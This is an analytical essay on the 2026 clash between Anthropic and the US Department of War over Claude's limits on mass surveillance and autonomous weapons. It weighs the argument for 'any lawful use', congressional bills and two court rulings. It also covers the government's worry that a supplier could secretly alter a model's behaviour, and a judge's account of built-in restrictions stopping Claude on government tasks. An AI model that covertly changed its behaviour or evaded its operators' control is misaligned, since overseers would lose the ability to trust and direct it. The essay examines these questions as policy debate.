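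The reply also weakens if a limit is partisan, meaning the company would lift it for a government it liked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at this when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Fortune took the remark as aimed at Anthropic. Amodei had accused Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump" in his leaked memo, and later apologised for the memo's tone. But Amodei wrote the memo after Trump's ban. The limits, which name uses rather than parties or agencies, were already in force when the Trump administration began using Claude at the Pentagon in 2025.

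Freedom of contract and conscience could protect a partisan limit as easily as a principled one, since a company might sincerely believe that it should not serve one party's administration. The arguments from product knowledge and gaps in the law would not justify such a limit, because the model's reliability and the wording of the statutes are the same whoever is president. The best test of Anthropic's motives would be whether it refused the same demand from a Democratic administration, but there is no public record of one making it.

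## The case for leaving every lawful use to elected government

Hegseth and his supporters argue that a supplier should not set limits like Anthropic's two at all, however good its reasons. They therefore do not need to show that the limits were foolish, and Hegseth himself called the company's concerns "understandable". The administration and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the think tank behind the only outside brief on the government's side, have stated this view most fully. Among technology executives, OpenAI's Sam Altman has come close to it, although his company keeps limits of its own.

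### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth set the policy on January 9, about six weeks before his ultimatum to Anthropic, in a Department of War (2026) memorandum on AI strategy to senior leaders. Most of the memorandum is about speed. He wanted three million staff to have access to commercial models, and he wanted AI agents to help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Suppliers were to get their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of models not behaving as people intend.

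The only sentence on usage policies, near the end, says the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Its acquisition office had 180 days to put "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services. Hegseth gave no separate reason for the rule. In the same paragraph he banned models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and ordered benchmarks for objectivity. The department was therefore setting conditions on how suppliers train their models while rejecting suppliers' conditions on how it uses them. A buyer may do that, but the justification has to come from other sources.

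### Voters cannot remove a supplier

Americans can vote out a president, along with the secretary of war, but they can't vote out Dario Amodei. Congress can also cut off money for a policy or question the people running it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, concludes that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people" and not to profit-seeking corporations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026).

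Readers who like Anthropic's limits can test the argument by imagining a supplier whose limits they would hate. Suppose a company with large sales in China sold the Pentagon a model and forbade its use in defending Taiwan. Most people would say the decision was not the company's to make, even if the company sincerely believed its rule would save lives. The argument is about who should decide, and it doesn't assume that officials are wiser than engineers.

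The D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to judges, who are also unelected. In April, it refused to suspend one of the designations. According to Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

Voters can hold a government accountable only for policies they know about, and even then each election settles hundreds of issues at once. They can judge an openly debated policy, such as whether to build autonomous weapons at all, but not a classified surveillance programme. The argument that government should decide because it answers to voters is therefore stronger when applied to Anthropic's limit on weapons than to its limit on surveillance.

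### Dependence in a crisis

The second argument is that armed forces come to depend on the products they adopt. Staff train on a product, contractors build it into other systems, and commanders plan around it, so replacing it takes months. If the seller objects to a use before a replacement is ready, the commander has no alternative, so even the possibility of an objection gives the seller bargaining power. Thayer says a supplier that can withhold access or put conditions on it creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

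Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, work this out in most detail. They define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control of six things when it uses AI:

- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles which task
- when to change or roll back a version
- what the system refuses to do
- the records of what it did
- the final approval of any action

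A supplier can weaken that control by building refusals into the model, changing it in an update, suspending access or hiding the reasons for a refusal. Control can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it, as officers get used to asking only for what the model will do. Having a person approve every action is not enough, in their view, if the supplier has already determined which options that person sees.

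Wei and Shu want the military to own the software that routes tasks, applies rules and keeps logs, with commercial models as replaceable parts behind it. They take no side between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and they do not propose an any-lawful-use clause. Their test is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, and it promotes a design whose inner workings they keep secret. But the test is a good one. Hegseth gives a similar order in his memorandum, which requires programme managers to build systems whose components they can swap quickly.

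By that test, the Pentagon was responsible for much of its dependence on Claude, because Anthropic's limits were already in the contract when the military came to rely on the model. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, puts more of the responsibility on the seller, arguing that a company that markets itself as indispensable to the country's future takes on duties along with the benefits.

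In his March memorandum, Michael warned that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The government later gave up the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model the military was already running. It had no evidence for this, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The government argued instead that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivering a new version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its remaining concern was distrust of the company itself.

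The D.C. Circuit was more receptive. Judge Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". Judge Lin considered the operation in her own case and found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. An executive's question to a contractor is not interference, but an officer who heard about it might sensibly prepare for a refusal next time. The evidence supports concern about uncertainty much better than concern about sabotage.

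### The rules the military already has

Officials also point out that "any lawful use" still has limits. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes restrict spying on Americans. The law of war requires forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, and forbids attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. On this view, a supplier's limit is unnecessary if it repeats the law, and if it goes further, the supplier is making law. In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

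The Defense Department's main internal rule on autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 text does not ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by choosing when and where to launch a weapon and what it may attack, without approving each strike.

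The directive also requires realistic testing, training and legal review. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use in the field. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer before development is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the post Michael now holds. Some systems are exempt from senior review, such as defences that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision, and the Deputy Secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

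The directive allows lethal autonomous weapons that pass a set of checks, while Anthropic ruled out using Claude for them at all. The department can fairly say that its process is serious, but not that the process made Anthropic's limit redundant.

### One set of terms for every supplier

Hegseth ordered the same clause for every AI contract, which has a practical advantage he did not spell out. Suppose the department buys from five companies, each with its own definition of mass surveillance and procedure for exceptions. An officer who moves a task from one model to another would have to check a different contract. A contractor that combines several models in one system would have to follow the strictest of their rules. New models arrive every few weeks, each perhaps with a revised policy, so nobody could plan with much confidence.

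This is a good argument for standard terms, but standard terms can contain limits. The department could write one list of prohibited uses and put it in every contract, which would give it the same predictability. Hegseth still needs the accountability argument to justify terms without such limits.

### Declining to buy, excluding and punishing

Officials have used these arguments to defend three kinds of action, often together. The government may decline to buy a product. It may exclude a supplier from its systems, including the parts that other contractors provide. It may also punish the supplier or compel it to serve.

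All four arguments support letting the government decline to buy. If elected officials are responsible for a war, they can choose tools that come without conditions they dislike. Anthropic agrees, and offered to help the government switch. But this power may have limits. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

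The case for excluding Claude rests on the dependence argument. If the military cannot rely on Claude in an emergency, the problem is the same whether the department buys it directly or a contractor builds it into targeting software. That reasoning applies to systems whose failure would endanger an operation, but it does not explain why Trump's order also covered agencies with no part in national security. The accountability argument adds little, because a department that has already switched to another supplier has kept its authority.

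None of these arguments justifies punishment. Hegseth's announced ban on all commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic would have covered a contractor that used Claude only for payroll, which creates no military dependence. Anthropic feared that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Punishing a company for public criticism also weakens accountability, because voters need to hear from people who understand the technology to judge how the government uses it.

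The case for compelling AI companies is harder to dismiss. Democracies have conscripted soldiers and directed factories in wartime, and anyone who accepts that elected lawmakers may do this can hardly say that an AI company is always exempt. The dependence argument supports a narrower duty to keep supplying a product while the military replaces it. But compelling a company to supply the government is hard to reconcile with excluding it. As Lin observed, Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security, yet days later he called its maker a national security threat.

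AFPI's statements differ on whether a company may refuse the government. Thayer accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", as long as it does not embed itself in military systems while keeping a veto. O'Neill says that a company that has sold into the defence market cannot claim the right to decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself. Taken literally, her position leaves such a company no way to withdraw. Blanche's position is closer to Thayer's. He asked for full access only "if its technology is integrated into our sensitive systems", so a company could avoid that demand by keeping its technology out of those systems.

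### Who decides what is lawful

The weak point in the case is the word "lawful". The executive's own lawyers usually decide first what it means, sometimes in secret, as they did for the bulk collection of phone records. Courts can correct a mistaken reading, but only if someone knows about the programme and sues, and judges often defer to the military. At the May hearing on Anthropic's designation, Katsas and Rao questioned whether their court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A challenge to a military use of AI would probably meet the same reluctance.

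The department can also rewrite many of its own limits. The secretary or deputy secretary can amend or cancel Directive 3000.09 without approval from Congress. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change.

Hegseth's memorandum adds to this worry. He told the department's digital and AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his strategy, and told Michael's office to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, and Hegseth did not exempt it. Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy targets. Hegseth did not list ethics as a blocker, but he did list testing and certification, which are central to the directive.

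Supporters of the government can fairly reply that a company can rewrite its rules too, with fewer people involved and no duty to tell Congress. A contract limit also would not have exposed a secret legal opinion, because Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do. Thayer accepts that "national security" must not end judicial review, so he would still let courts reject what the executive's lawyers say. Fox News reported that during the war with Iran, the US military said humans make the final decisions when it uses AI tools.

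These replies show that a supplier's limit is a poor remedy for secret law, but they are weaker evidence that lawfulness is a sufficient limit on the government. Congress did end the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, as the accountability argument would predict, but only after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked the programme's existence in 2013. Most voters had not known about it until then.

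## The case that lasting limits must be written into law

People who hold the third view want important limits written into law, so that they don't depend on promises their makers can withdraw. Anthropic could have dropped its two limits with an email, and Hegseth can rewrite the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons just as easily. People who hold this view may agree with Anthropic about surveillance, or with Hegseth about who should run a war, but they think neither arrangement is good enough.

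Abiri makes this case against companies, arguing that their voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient". He blames the way companies are built rather than bad faith. His example is OpenAI, which announced personalised advertising in January 2026 although Sam Altman had called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling". But Altman had also called advertising a last resort, so he had promised less than Abiri implies.

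Abiri would object even to a company that never changed its values, because publishing them doesn't give it public authority to impose them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model. Only about half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own list. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment. The participants weren't elected either, but their answers suggest that a company's values don't represent the public's well.

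Officials' assurances are no firmer. On June 5, Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. The directive was the department's best evidence that it did not need a supplier's limit on autonomous weapons. The executive branch can rewrite it without anyone else's agreement, though the new version might be stricter.

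### What makes a promise binding

A company's promise to limit its own conduct raises what economists and political scientists call the problem of credible commitment. Suppose a company promises never to sell its model for a certain use, and a customer later offers a large contract for that use. The company now gains by breaking its promise. Anyone relying on the promise could have foreseen this and would have trusted it less from the start. To be believed, the company has to arrange in advance that it would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise.

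Let G be the gain from breaking the promise, C the cost if somebody holds the company to account, and p the chance that somebody does. A company that cares only about its own interest keeps the promise if

p × C > G

Suppose a hypothetical company is offered a $200 million contract that would require it to break a promise. If it is certain to lose $50 million in goodwill by accepting, and nothing else, it breaks the promise. If a regulator also has a 30% chance of imposing a $1 billion fine, the expected cost rises to $350 million, so the company turns the contract down.

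A company can give itself some reason to keep a commitment by staking its reputation on it, but it can also explain away a breach as a response to new evidence. An outsider with the power to punish breaches is a more dependable safeguard. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being open to lawsuits, which sounds like a burden, allows a company to make promises that others will rely on.

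Government pressure affects the other side of the inequality. Hegseth's threats made G very large, because giving in would have spared Anthropic the billions of dollars in revenue it later feared losing. No regulator would have fined it for giving in. Anthropic held out anyway, so conviction can sometimes keep a company to its commitments without a penalty. But outsiders could not have been sure beforehand that Anthropic would hold out, and they can't be sure that it would under its next chief executive.

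The problem is harder for governments, because a government that breaks its word may also control the enforcement. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied English kings who failed to repay loans on the agreed terms. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament took control of the Crown's finances, and lenders trusted the government with much larger sums. The promise to repay was more believable because the king could no longer cancel it alone.

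Congress and the courts are the outside bodies that can enforce limits on the Department of War, but the courts can enforce only limits that exist in law. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation because Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, according to Clearinghouse. If Congress grants an official broad power, judges will usually let that official decide how to use it.

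A statute would also settle much of the argument over contracts. A new legal ban would narrow what Hegseth's any-lawful-use clause permits in every contract at once, without any supplier having to refuse a request. Hegseth would have little basis for objecting to a private veto, because elected lawmakers would have set the limit.

### When the threat of a law is enough

Companies sometimes behave better because they expect a law, even if it never comes. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled companies that clean up voluntarily so that campaigners won't think legislation is worth fighting for. Consistent with the model, companies in the United States cut toxic releases more where membership of conservation groups, the economists' measure of the threat of regulation, was higher.

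Voluntary rules did worse where nobody could punish a breach. After the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in India, the American chemical industry set up Responsible Care, a programme with no real sanctions for members who fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside the programme.

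This makes it hard for AI companies' promises to be both strong and independent. A company takes its promises more seriously when a government might legislate, but a government with that much influence can also demand that the company weaken them. The same administration pressed Anthropic to loosen its use limits in February and to hold back its models in June.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act. Sites were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions.

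The finding on pollution supports general laws over ultimatums, though the comparison with AI is imperfect because a chemical plant's regulator is seldom also one of its most important customers. A legislature has to vote in public for a rule that covers every company, whereas Hegseth could threaten one company in a private meeting. Legislators can also pressure individual companies, but they have a harder time carrying out their threats.

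### The bills of 2026

Senators started drafting limits on military AI within two weeks of Anthropic's February deadline. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported on March 11 that Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, hoped to attach his draft to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year.

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced her bill first, on March 17. Some military decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide", according to a summary, Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026). The six-page *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would forbid the Pentagon to use AI in three ways:

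- to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon
- to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis"
- to kill with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision"

The surveillance ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it would cover phone location records bought from a data broker. The ACLU and CDT were worried about the gap in the law for such purchases. For other uses of AI in autonomous weapons, Slotkin's bill requires compliance with Directive 3000.09 as it stood on January 25, 2023, so loosening the directive later would not weaken the statute.

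The secretary could waive only the weapons ban, for up to a year at a time. He would have to certify personally that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the system made no more errors than trained people doing the same job. But the bill sets no penalty for breaking the bans and creates no new right to sue. By June it had no co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026).

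Several rival bills followed in June. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would also ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would make a named commander answerable for each engagement or class of engagements. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wanted weapons designed so that operators understand what the weapons are doing, and wanted the department to keep records of targeting decisions. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares these bills in detail.

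The most influential bill came from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defence spending and armed services panels. Their press release, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), linked the bill directly to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against" AI companies that insisted on safeguards. But their summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), describes an instruction to use AI as widely as practicable. Under the bill, operators must be able to manually override a system until it is about as reliable as one with a crew.

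*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the Coons–Reed text into its defence bill, and that the Republican majority accepted it. The week before the committee took up the bill, Slotkin said she expected its starting text to include her March proposal, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement. "It wouldn't have made it in there if it were a controversial thing," she said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*.

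| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would check | Exceptions | Status on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Nuclear launch by AI; tracking people in the US without an individual legal basis; autonomous killing without appropriate human judgment | The secretary certifies waivers and notifies Congress within five days | Renewable one-year waiver, for weapons only | Introduced March 17; similar bans entered the Senate defence bill |
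| Gillibrand | AI in nuclear launch and targeting; domestic surveillance; most fully autonomous weapons | Senior Pentagon officials approve "high-consequence actions"; audits | Delayed notice to Congress for some uses if disclosure would endanger national security | Introduced June 2 |
| Coons and Reed | Nuclear launch decisions by AI; warrantless tracking of people in the US; autonomous killing without appropriate human judgment | Pentagon research, testing and privacy officials; yearly reports to Congress until 2037 | Some reviews waived for systems judged "safer and more reliable", under constant supervision, if Congress does not object | Introduced June 8; basis of the Senate defence bill |
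| Senate defence bill | The same three broad uses | Pentagon reviewers and testers, with a register of failures | No waiver of the three bans | Committee approved it in June; negotiators then combined the two chambers' bills |
| House defence bill | Leaves most limits to an updated Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon, with a programme for reporting AI incidents | Largely for the Pentagon to decide | House passed it on July 22; negotiators then combined the two chambers' bills |

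On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text. The bans the committee approved are not law. Negotiators can change or drop any provision from the summer drafts, and the compromise needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The stand-alone bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

### Weaker limits than Anthropic's

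A legislature might choose weaker limits than a company's. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare at all. The Senate committee would allow autonomous weapons with "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase taken from the Pentagon's directive. It also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang notes that the phrase about human judgment has lacked a clear definition. The committee tried to supply one by requiring that people be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that its makers build in manual control as a fail-safe.

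The comparison is less one-sided on surveillance. Anthropic's limit protected Americans from mass surveillance, while the Senate bill would protect individuals in the United States. The bill would therefore cover a foreign student in Ohio, whom Anthropic's limit did not promise to protect, but it might not cover an American living in Berlin. It is also less specific about surveillance than the rival Democratic bills, and it applies only to the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency but not the FBI or the immigration authorities.

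None of these bills would stop the military from using AI to help choose bombing targets, as long as people make the final decision. According to Just Security, most of the uses likely to affect civilians in war fall outside the bans. The US military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign in Iran. One officer reviewing them all would have had about a minute and a half for each. Many people share such work, but at that speed a requirement of human approval may mean little.

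Abiri asks whether AI should pick bombing targets, and the Senate committee's answer is roughly that AI is allowed to help. This may disappoint people who prefer Anthropic's limits, but anyone who argues that elected lawmakers should decide has to accept that they will sometimes decide differently. Anthropic could still refuse to supply its AI for a use that Congress allowed, because the statute would determine only what the government may do.

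### Company leaders who ask for law

Dario Amodei has asked Congress to bind his own company, though on a different subject. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law requiring companies that build the most advanced models to assess the models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block training runs it judged too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

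Because these duties fall on developers, they would make safety commitments legally binding without limiting what the Pentagon may do with a model. Amodei wants Congress to strengthen the consequences of breaking a promise for both Anthropic and its rivals. Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed his earlier call for a slowdown in September, but they may be less willing to accept a particular statute that enforces one.

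David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. For example, a large company might welcome expensive tests because it can pay for them and a new competitor cannot. Established companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology, so a regulator may rely on those companies for advice and staff.

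Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show that the plan is bad. The plan's heaviest duties would fall on Anthropic itself, and the government could stop Anthropic's training runs. Rules confined to the frontier would pose little threat to start-ups that use existing models, but evaluators and waiting periods would slow a company trying to reach the frontier just as it was catching up. Congress could reduce that danger by applying the duties only above a high level of capability and by paying for some of the testing. Anthropic also seems unlikely to have captured an administration that blacklisted it, although a future administration might be friendlier.

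The power to block training is a bigger worry for a company's independence. A statute that defined when the government may block a model and let the company challenge the decision would be more predictable than the Commerce Department's secret letter in June. But if Congress left the criteria vague, officials could use that power to punish a company whose policies they disliked. Amodei's proposal would then strengthen Anthropic's safety commitments but make it easier for officials to pressure the company over its use limits.

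### Delay and enforcement

In her office's press release *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin admits that Congress is "behind in putting left and right limits on the use of AI". More than nine months after Anthropic's deadline, Congress had a negotiated text but still no new law. In July a Senate vote to start work on the defence bill failed by 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Such motions need 60 votes. The Pentagon stopped using Claude before the negotiators published their compromise.

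The annual defence bill is still the best route, because Congress reliably passes one. But it ties AI limits to many other measures. The negotiated version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also contains an act on water projects and another on forests. Small Wars Journal reported that Kelly voted against the Senate committee's bill, citing its $1.15 trillion price, even though it included his own AI provision. Opponents can also use each year's bill to try to remove a limit, although they need both chambers and normally the president to agree.

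A company can adopt a rule in a day, so its limits are useful while a legislature is deciding. Abiri calls Anthropic's constitution a "placeholder" for public rules that do not exist yet, and the company's use limits served a similar purpose. The limits also brought the subject to Congress's attention. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the any-lawful-use clause, Coons and Reed would have had no blacklisting to respond to. Supporters of legislation therefore have a reason to protect companies that refuse such terms, even if they do not want companies to make the final decision.

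Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for law. The Coons–Reed bill would give the main review of new systems to the post held by Emil Michael, who opposed Anthropic in the negotiations. Realistic weapons testing would go to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to Liang. The department's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide how much human judgment is "appropriate". One critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, said it was "misleading" to suggest the proposed legislation would "prohibit" military use of AI.

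The bills would give Congress some information it could use to check the department. A secretary who waived Slotkin's weapons ban would have to explain why in an unclassified notice, which could have a classified annex. But this depends on officials reporting honestly, and an official who broke the surveillance ban would have little reason to tell Congress. MeriTalk describes another proposal that would give staff confidential and anonymous channels for reporting misuse of AI and protect those who used them. This would help more than another report by the department on its own conduct.

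## Whether US law protects a company that refuses

No federal statute gives an AI company a right to keep a use limit, and Congress has not yet enacted any of the proposed limits on military AI. A company that refuses the government's terms therefore has to rely on older laws that restrict how officials may respond. Procurement statutes define when the government may exclude a supplier. The First Amendment forbids retaliation, and the Fifth Amendment requires due process, which usually means notice and a chance to answer before the government takes something away. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can set aside agency decisions that break the law or lack a reasoned basis.

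In 2026 two federal courts applied these rules to the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. Judge Lin ruled for the company in August, and a divided D.C. Circuit ruled against it in September.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Section 3252 grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In 2018, Congress reused much of Section 3252's wording in Section 4713, with several changes.

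| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | To "deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | To "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function |
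| Who can use the power | The defence secretary and the heads of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside | The court upheld the designation |

Both laws require officials to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 also entitles the supplier to notice and time to respond before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Section 3252 has no such requirement. Lin presumed that Congress left it out because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights.

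Neither definition mentions a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. The courts had to decide whether Anthropic fell within them anyway.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. To prove retaliation, a company generally has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing even without the speech.

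The most direct evidence of motive came from the department's memorandum justifying the designation. Emil Michael wrote in it that Anthropic had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and he cited this as one reason the risk had grown. The government argued that it could not trust such a company to protect the integrity of its models. Lin held that officials could not impose sweeping penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". If distrust of a critic were enough, the government could exclude almost any supplier that complained about it in public.

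The government also changed its reasons, from interference with a running model to distrust of the company. It cited Amodei's leaked memo as well, although the record contains no sign that Hegseth had seen it when he signed the designation. Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings came even earlier, before Michael had finished his memorandum.

Lin then compared what officials wrote about Anthropic with how they dealt with it. Michael was still negotiating contract language with Amodei on March 4. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. The National Security Agency belongs to the Department of War, so part of the department was apparently adopting a new model from a company that Hegseth had called a security risk. Officials might negotiate with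 a company they dislike, but they are less likely to install new software from one they believe would sabotage them. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic.

Thayer responded that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. That is a better argument for dropping Claude than for the ban on all commercial dealings.

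The government has more freedom to act against a contractor over speech than against a private citizen. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler had criticised the county board, which then ended his contract. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing existing government work because of their speech. But it told courts to weigh that protection against the government's interests as a buyer, under the test from an earlier case, *Pickering v. Board of Education*. Lin held that this test did not apply to the measures against Anthropic and that the government would lose under it anyway. The government's interests as a buyer can justify choosing which products it uses, but Hegseth had tried to control what private companies bought from each other.

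On due process, Lin found that the measures threatened a liberty interest, which courts recognise when an official label damages a company's reputation and shuts it out of its trade. She also found a serious risk of error and no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. The six-month transition supports her finding on urgency. According to Clearinghouse, Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the department kept using Claude during that period while forbidding contractors to use it.

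Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252. The section did not authorise Hegseth to exclude a company from other agencies, or to make every defence contractor stop dealing with it. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but the officials who recommended the designation relied on an analysis from the Chief Information Officer and attached Michael's memorandum. The government conceded procedural errors, which Lin held were not harmless.

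Finally, she found the designation arbitrary. The department had not explained how Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, or why its own testing before deployment would miss a hidden change. Its records also did not show what less intrusive measures it had considered.

Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favor of some agencies that had done nothing relevant or had taken only temporary measures.

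### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Rao, started from the ordinary meaning of the words in Section 4713. He read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Under these definitions, a company manipulates its model by controlling how the model behaves, and denies a function by declining to allow a use.

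The majority did not require a bad motive for a company to be a supply chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny, Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under this reading, a foreign spy who disables a weapon and an American company that openly restricts one can both be supply chain risks.

Anthropic had argued that it had no "kill switch" for a model the military was already using. The majority replied that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and so depends on Anthropic for new versions, which the company shapes through training. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Katsas had set aside the concern about a kill switch but still objected that "The model is unpredictable". The government's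 lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models, so the better reason for singling out Anthropic is that the company might set new limits. It could refuse another term or train a future model to follow those limits.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But it found that the department had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The majority saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion, so it found no retaliation.

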